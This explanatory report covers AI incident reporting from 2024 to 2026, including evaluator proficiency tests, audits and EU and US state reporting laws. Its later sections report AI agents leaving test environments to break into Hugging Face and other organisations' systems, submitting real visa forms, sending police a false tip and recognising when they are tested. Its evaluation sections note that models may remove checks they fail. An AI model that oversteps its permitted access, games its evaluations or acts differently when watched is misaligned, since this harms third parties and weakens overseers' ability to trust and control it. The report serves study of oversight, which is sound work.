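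Extending the duty to everyone would create its own problems. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many presumably made by small teams without lawyers or safety staff. Wei and Heim suggest that national and international systems handle severe incidents and those with lessons for a whole industry, while local or industry systems accept minor ones.

Even a broad duty may not produce much evidence about open models. The logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep may not exist if a criminal ran the agent on a private computer. The victim may be the only person with both a record of the attack and a reason to report it, so a system that accepted reports only from developers would probably receive no report of it.

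## 2024 to 2026: evaluating and auditing AI models across organisations

Incident reports describe failures after they happen, while evaluators look for them earlier. Other organisations can use an evaluation result only if a second evaluator would get roughly the same one. In 2024, government institutes began to check this by measuring the same thing and comparing their answers, much as Pennsylvania's hospital laboratories had done in 1946.

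### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B as they prepared for the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. They wanted to learn about testing methods more than about the model.

One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that reasons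 correctly but reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction.

The institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

| Institute | Maths (% correct, final) | Reading (F1 score) | Instructions for the reading test |
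|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, with no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The reading scores differed by more than 9 points because the American institute had spent extra time improving its instructions, not because either institute had made a mistake. The American score better reflects what the model can do with expert help, and the British score better reflects what it does with a simple request. A model has no single reading score independent of its instructions, so the institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across different instructions and registering the details of a test before running it.

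### Automated judges and human annotators

Nine members of the network ran a second exercise in 2025: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, refused harmful requests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia repeated the Mandarin tests, both on slightly different computing set-ups.

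Another language model judged every response, and people who knew the language checked its judgements. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Vij and colleagues thought the automated judge was promising but still needed human oversight, especially for responses with mixed signals. In several languages, for example, models gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

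The same nine members then tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on hacking. For the first, Singapore gave two agents simulated tools, such as email, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Korea ran their own variations.

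Two models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human annotators recognised this as malicious, but the automated judges treated it as an ordinary request.

How such disagreements affect a score depends on their direction. Suppose human annotators pass an agent on 40 of 100 tasks and the judge disagrees on 25. If the judge is too lenient on all 25, it gives 65 passes. If it is too lenient on 13 and too strict on 12, it gives 41, which looks accurate although a quarter of its judgements differ from the humans'. Judges in the exercise were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct their scores.

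The annotators' labels are an imperfect reference too. For example, annotators disagreed over whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. After the second exercise, participants asked for the automated judges' verdicts to be kept out of the annotators' main worksheet, so that annotators would not simply follow them. Forensic laboratories use blind checks for the same reason.

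An agent can also score well on safety because it lacks ability. One agent resisted malicious instructions hidden in its material better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and concluded that the agent was worse at carrying out the instructions rather than more careful. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

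### Which settings changed the agents' scores

For the hacking tests, the UK's AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on two sets of security challenges. They gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature (more random choice of words) | Model E did worse above 0.85, while model F changed little |
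| Limit raised from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no additional successes |
| More attempts per task | Uncertainty fell up to five attempts, then levelled off |
| Extra instructions about reasoning | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | No significant effect on success, but much more text written |

(The summary of the hacking tests swaps the two models' reactions to temperature, but the detailed results agree with the table.)

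These findings may not apply to stronger models. Extra tokens didn't help model E because it tended to use them to repeat failed ideas, and model F seldom reached the limit, often because it gave up first. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's simulated network was still improving at 100 million tokens. Removing a tool had little effect partly because the agents found workarounds, such as running commands through the tool they still had.

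Faults in the tests also lowered scores. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of one agent's 10 attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. The models could have solved some of these tasks another way, so the percentages don't measure how many failures the faults caused. If evaluators all use the same faulty test, they will agree on a score that is too low.

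### A proficiency test with five evaluators

Here is an invented example of a proficiency test for AI evaluators. Five of them run one model on the same 100 tasks and report that it solved 62, 64, 61, 63 and 48. The median is 62. The distances from it are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 14, and their median is 1, which gives a robust standard deviation of about 1.5. The last evaluator's z-score is therefore:

z = (48 − 62) ÷ 1.483 = −9.4

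This makes the last evaluator look hopelessly wrong. However, a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the first four results may be close together partly by luck. If the model had a 62% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, the standard deviation between runs would be:

√(100 × 0.62 × 0.38) = 4.9 tasks

The z-score would then be only −2.9. For independent tasks with an average success rate of 62%, 4.9 is an upper bound, because tasks that the model always solves or always fails add no variation between runs. Here is how the z-score changes with the assumption:

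| Source of the standard deviation | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the five results | 1.5 | −9.4 |
| Model always solves 50 tasks, never solves 26 and solves 24 half the time | 2.4 | −5.7 |
| Model has a 62% chance on every task | 4.9 | −2.9 |

By the usual rules for laboratories, −2.9 is a warning and the other two scores require action. With only five evaluators, the median is uncertain, and allowing for this would change −2.9 to about −2.5. The organiser should investigate, but can't yet conclude that the last evaluator made a mistake. Running the model several times would show how much its results vary. In the hacking exercise, model F sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 45 of the 79 tasks in one set, so results can vary considerably.

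The organiser could then look for the cause in this order:

1. Compare the answers task by task. If the last evaluator's extra failures are blank or break off in the middle, a limit on length is the likely cause.
2. Exchange the scoring programs. If another evaluator's program marks the same 48-point transcripts at 62, the problem is in the scoring. If it also gives 48, the model's answers were different.
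3. Compare the model version, the company running it, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts.
4. Have everyone repeat the test several times with an agreed set-up.
5. Read the successful transcripts from the other four evaluators as well.

The last step matters because the majority could be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may look up answers online, remove checks that they fail or find solutions left in the test environment. If four evaluators left internet access on and the fifth turned it off, the fifth's result of 48 could be the best measurement.

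### Formats for publishing results

These checks require records that evaluators often don't publish. Three recent formats are meant to improve this, each for a different use:

| Format | Use | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological tests | How the test relates to a threat, how testers built and scored it, how they got the model to do its best, results and human comparisons, and what they conclude |
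| Every Eval Ever | A shared, machine-readable collection of results from any test | Who ran the test, the exact model, the testing software, what the metric means and the score, with room for settings and individual answers |
| The network's guidance | Outside evaluators who run automatically scored tests | Full logs of the model and any automated judge, the model version and provider, the version of the code, and all settings |

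STREAM is designed for readers who must decide whether a test supports a developer's claim about danger, but even an excellent STREAM report could be unreadable to a program. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR's staff contributed to STREAM. Every Eval Ever, a format from a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, lets a program find and compare thousands of scores, though a developer could fill in every field without explaining why a test matters. Neither format can recover test settings that nobody recorded.

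Full disclosure can also be dangerous. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper in which Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons or methods of defeating safeguards. Other evaluators could then understand a sensitive test but not repeat it. A trusted group could share the questions privately, as the three institutes shared their transcripts in 2024.

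### Rivals test each other's models

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the exercise. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors. Anthropic judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse.

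A high refusal rate makes the first result hard to summarise in one number. Suppose two models face 100 questions:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Bold model | 10 | 50 | 40 | 44% |

The cautious model gives a quarter as many wrong answers as the bold one, mostly because it answers so rarely. It also gives fewer than half as many right answers, and the answers it does give are only somewhat more reliable. A hospital might prefer the cautious model, and someone writing pub quiz questions might prefer the bold one.

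Each company could find problems that the other's tests had missed. But the exercise was not a proficiency test, because the companies did not run one agreed test on one model and compare scores. Each company also had more experience getting good results from its own models than from its competitor's, which could make the competitor's models look worse.

### METR's pilot with four companies

A third party can examine several competitors in the same way, without any of them seeing the others' secrets. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at the risk that people might lose control of AI agents working inside the companies. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped to negotiate the agreements. The procedure had four main parts:

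1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.
2. The companies answered questionnaires and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and what controls were in place.
3. METR combined this with its own tests and other evidence, then wrote a private report for each company.
4. METR published a joint report in May 2026, after the companies had approved what it could disclose.

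METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how researchers tested the models' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. They found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. METR also collected incidents from public documents and from private reports by the companies, so the pilot served partly as a confidential incident-reporting system.

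Most risk assessments cover one model at its public release. METR instead examined whole companies at a point in time and thinks these assessments could be repeated periodically, which would cover models that only employees use. Nuclear operators have long had regular peer visits, but their grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) affect their insurance premiums, while a poor assessment from METR has no such automatic consequence.

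The private reports let METR discuss confidential details that would not be useful to the public but could help a company fix a problem. However, because companies approve the published reports, outsiders cannot judge what those reports leave out. METR also depends on companies for some of its resources, and says those it has worked with have provided access and tokens that it uses in its research.

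### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors checked for themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Baseline for all frontier developers |
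| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | A broader range of systems and practices, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its staff review every serious safety warning within a day. An auditor working at a low level might read the policy and a sample of warnings chosen by the company. With more access, the auditor could choose the sample and interview the staff. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that nobody had deleted warnings before the visit.

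Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best current practice. They wrote too early to assess METR's pilot, which had some features of level 2 because it covered whole companies and used non-public information. The pilot still relied partly on the companies' answers.

The proposal includes several rules to keep auditors independent:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
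- Standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a sympathetic auditor.
- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's.
- Companies can correct factual errors in a draft but cannot influence its conclusions.

The hardest problem is how to pay auditors, because an auditor whose income comes from the audited company has a reason to be lenient. The firm that tests firearms examiners faced similar commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to inspect them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations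 that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, although the proposed changes would constrain them too.

An audit can become outdated within days if the company changes its model or the software around it. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important condition changed. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as management. They would review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the rest continuously.

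### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

An evaluator who uses a model through a company's online service may be unable to repeat a test if results disagree, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the model. A laboratory organiser, by contrast, can keep spare vials of a sample for retesting. Even an open model can behave differently when different firms run it, because some store its numbers less precisely to save money or limit how much text it can process at once.

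The International Network's guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences, to catch errors in how the model was run. This could introduce a bias, because evaluators who look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer will correct scores that are wrongly low but miss errors in scores that match. Also checking some results that match the developer's would reduce this problem.

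The answers to an AI test can leak into a model's training data, a problem that blood tests don't have. Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-task test unaided, but its training data included the answers to 20 of the tasks. It solves those 20 and half of the other 80, so it scores 60 instead of 50. Every evaluator who uses the test will get about 60, so comparing their results won't reveal that the score is inflated.

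Organisers can keep questions secret, but each extra participant makes a leak more likely. Evaluators can also overfit a test by adjusting their instructions until the score improves. The guidance therefore tells them to experiment on one set of questions and report results from another, and suggests reserving 20 to 30% for the final test as a starting point. Keeping only 25 of 100 tasks for the final test roughly doubles the upper bound on chance variation in the example above, from 4.9 to 9.7 percentage points.

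Blind tests are also harder to run in AI evaluation. In a drug-testing laboratory, the organiser has to hide the test from the staff, but an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. During the English tests in the third exercise, one agent appeared to know it was in a simulation at least twice, and the other at least five times. In one case, an agent created a fake identity for a Social Security application while describing the task as an exercise. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because it believes nothing is real, so recognition could distort a safety score in either direction. Evaluators can search transcripts for signs of recognition, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

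Finally, a proficiency test requires several evaluators with the same access. The network's exercises mostly used open models, which all members could run. Few organisations can examine a developer's unreleased models, and when METR is the only outsider to do so, nobody can calculate how far its result lies from the median. A second evaluator could reveal a disagreement, but it would usually take a third to suggest whose result was unusual.

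### The dispute over the US evaluation centre

A government evaluator could provide one of those additional measurements, if companies gave it access and the public trusted it. In the United States, this is the job of a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

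The following month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

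The centre lacks money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR, by comparison, said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, part of which it plans to spend on risk assessments and incident investigations. The centre has also lacked a permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and his predecessor lasted only days.

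The published accounts describe a change in who supervises the staff, but don't show that anyone has altered a result. It is clearer that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which Congress began asking about in August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Whether or not the White House interferes with the centre's results, other evaluators have no new public ones to compare with their own until publication resumes.

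## 2024 to 2026: what the law requires developers to report

Developers can mostly choose whether to let outsiders evaluate their models, but some now have a legal duty to report incidents. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found such a duty for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has escaped the company's control.

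### Two duties in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk.

Both articles require reports of a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

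- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have criticised several of these terms as vague.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Jones Walker, 2025). Article 55 only requires a report "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, gives a company 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

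Published sources give different dates for when Article 73 takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates differ because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

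Both accounts may be right. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to the two later dates. If Article 73 has applied since August, it probably has little practical effect until the Act starts to classify systems as high-risk.

### The laws compared

The California column below follows the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarises its penalties.

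| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models | As in California |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Essentially as in California | As in California |
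| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
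| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | As for Article 73 | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidential | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | As for Article 73 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| In effect | August 2026, or December 2027 in practice | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

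The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. Suppose an agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient is hurt. On 1 March the developer finds logs suggesting that its agent was responsible, and on 20 March it confirms this. Illinois counts from when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", so the report could be due on 4 March. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. The developer could argue that it did so on 20 March, which would make the report due on 4 April.

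In California and Illinois, only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it.

The state penalties are small, even for large companies. If a company had a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which would add €60 million at the same 10% chance. Regulators may impose far less than the maximum.

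California and Illinois may also let a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

### From an expert report to California's law

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that was broader than SB 53. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended a system for reporting "adverse events", a term from medicine. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is meant to implement the report's recommendations, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

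The report's influence shows in the law's opening findings, which state that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's effects after deployment. The law also covers models that only a company's own staff use, and its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

The enacted law requires companies to report loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. This is narrower than a press release from the bill's author suggested. The release, published by the California State Senate, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The law's definition of a catastrophe, however, became broader. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the final text counts death or serious injury to more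 than 50 people.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

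Reports will be difficult to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers. If the first report described an agent that broke into a software platform, most readers would know whose agent it was. The office could avoid this by publishing only totals, but other developers can't fix a fault if they learn only that an incident occurred. NASA can publish individual accounts from pilots because it receives thousands of them a month.

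### An intrusion that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of the test environment and enters another company's systems, which costs that company $2 million in repairs. It injures nobody and does not take any model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. California's law defines a critical safety incident in four clauses:

| Clause | Does the intrusion qualify? |
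|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

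The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one kind of conduct under the clause on catastrophic risk. The clause also requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. On a strict reading, $2 million in repairs means that no such risk materialised. On a looser reading, the repairs are enough if the intrusion could have led to a catastrophe, but the state would still have to show that the catastrophe was foreseeable.

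The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. Whether it applies depends on the logs, because an agent deceives its developer if it falsifies its activity record, but not if it simply finds an open route to the internet. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking skill might not qualify. The hardest requirement to establish is "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge this when it decides whether to report.

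Illinois uses the same four clauses and New York essentially the same definition, so the intrusion would probably fall outside their laws as well.

In the EU, Article 73 probably wouldn't apply to a general-purpose model in an internal test, because such a model is not a high-risk system on the market. Under Article 55, the intrusion wouldn't qualify on the grounds of death or injury, because it caused neither. A software platform may not be critical infrastructure, and a disruption that engineers can repair is not irreversible. The clause on fundamental rights might apply if the agent had read Europeans' personal data. It is unclear whether $2 million in repairs is "serious harm to property".

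The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding. A company that signed the Code would find it harder to justify not reporting a breach, because the Code expressly sets a deadline for reporting serious ones.

The Act also exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. Experts disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think it was but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably did not cover it.

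### How regulators responded in 2026

California officials judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November.

California sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The allegations were unproven as of 6 December. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to its author's press release, so a claim for such harm needs another legal basis. The law does, however, allow the attorney general to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, whether or not an incident is reportable.

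Prosecutors would have difficulty using the main federal anti-hacking law when an AI system acts by itself. The law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta argue that no one is clearly responsible in such cases.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office about the break-in. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Later that month the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

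In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported further action over the OpenAI incident and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model entered three organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post on the Euronews story, says the AI Office found that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. The office sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

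The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December, though some accounts call this an investigation. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

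A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so the missing report does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the rules.

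### Narrow and wide triggers

A narrow trigger keeps reports few and serious, so that a small state office can read each one carefully. It also limits how much evidence companies must hand over. The state laws protect reports from public-records requests, but they don't give reporting companies immunity from lawsuits. In the EU, under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection, too, is much weaker than immunity.

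The main argument for a wider reporting trigger is that warnings often come from events that hurt nobody. A rule limited to events that caused death or injury would not have covered the near miss at Davis-Besse that preceded the Three Mile Island accident.

Narrow triggers also produce too few reports to show whether danger is increasing. Suppose that AI incidents that injure someone happen once every five years on average, while intrusions that injure nobody happen 20 times a year. If incidents occur independently and companies report all of them, a regulator that hears only about injuries will receive no reports in 82% of years. If the danger doubles, it will still receive none in 67% of years, so a year without reports is very weak evidence of safety. If companies also had to report intrusions, the regulator would see them rise from about 20 to about 40 a year, a far larger increase than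 chance would normally explain.

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, rather than from reports required by law. This is limited evidence against the current thresholds, because the laws keep reports confidential, so the public might not hear of an incident even if it was reported. The statement by California's officials is better evidence, because it concerns a specific incident that the law did not require OpenAI to report.

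A law could set a broad but precise trigger by requiring a report whenever a developer's model enters an outside computer system without permission. This would be easier to apply than a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", and would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might also produce many reports of trivial intrusions, so regulators would need a short reporting form for those.

States have some other ways to learn about danger inside a company. In California and Illinois, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Both states' laws also protect safety staff who report a substantial danger to the authorities. But the summaries depend on the developer's own judgement, and an employee has to be willing to come forward.

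California's threshold may not change soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but need not do so for the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law, but the first is not due until 2029.

### Investigations and lessons for other developers

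None of the state laws requires an independent investigation of an incident. California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An official could not determine the cause of the incident from those four answers. Reports under the EU's Code should include more, such as the company's own analysis of the root cause and any related near misses it has found. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation either.

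Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, so an auditor could check whether a company followed its procedure for responding to incidents without working out why an agent broke into another company.

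The laws also don't require anyone to share lessons with other developers. California and Illinois allow officials to send reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but don't mention competitors with similar models. According to PolicyRisk, however, New York's new office can make rules that require more reporting, such as follow-ups after an incident and plans for sharing information.

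## May to November 2026: incidents during AI testing and how they became known

In most of the AI test incidents of 2026, an agent acted outside the limits of its test, for example by entering another organisation's computers or submitting a form on a real government website. Companies, evaluators and victims published accounts of the incidents, whether or not the law required them to. These accounts show who found each incident and include enough dates to work out how long it went unnoticed.

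### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Incident | Occurred | First noticed | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | From 10 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI on 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Agents act outside a test at the UK's AISI | 25 to 28 July | By AISI, 28 July | Before 4 August | 4 August |
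| OpenAI's model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | By OpenAI, before it told Australia | 84 days after the event | By 24 September |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April onwards | By Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | By Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September |
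| Claude submits 20 visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | By Anthropic, before 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | By Anthropic, 28 September | By 9 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face appears to be the only organisation in the table that discovered an intrusion before the agent's operator did. It stopped the attack and published an account on 16 July, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. Its description of the attacker, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, included the words "used LLM still not known". On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI's security team of unusual activity on the company's own network. The team connected this to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

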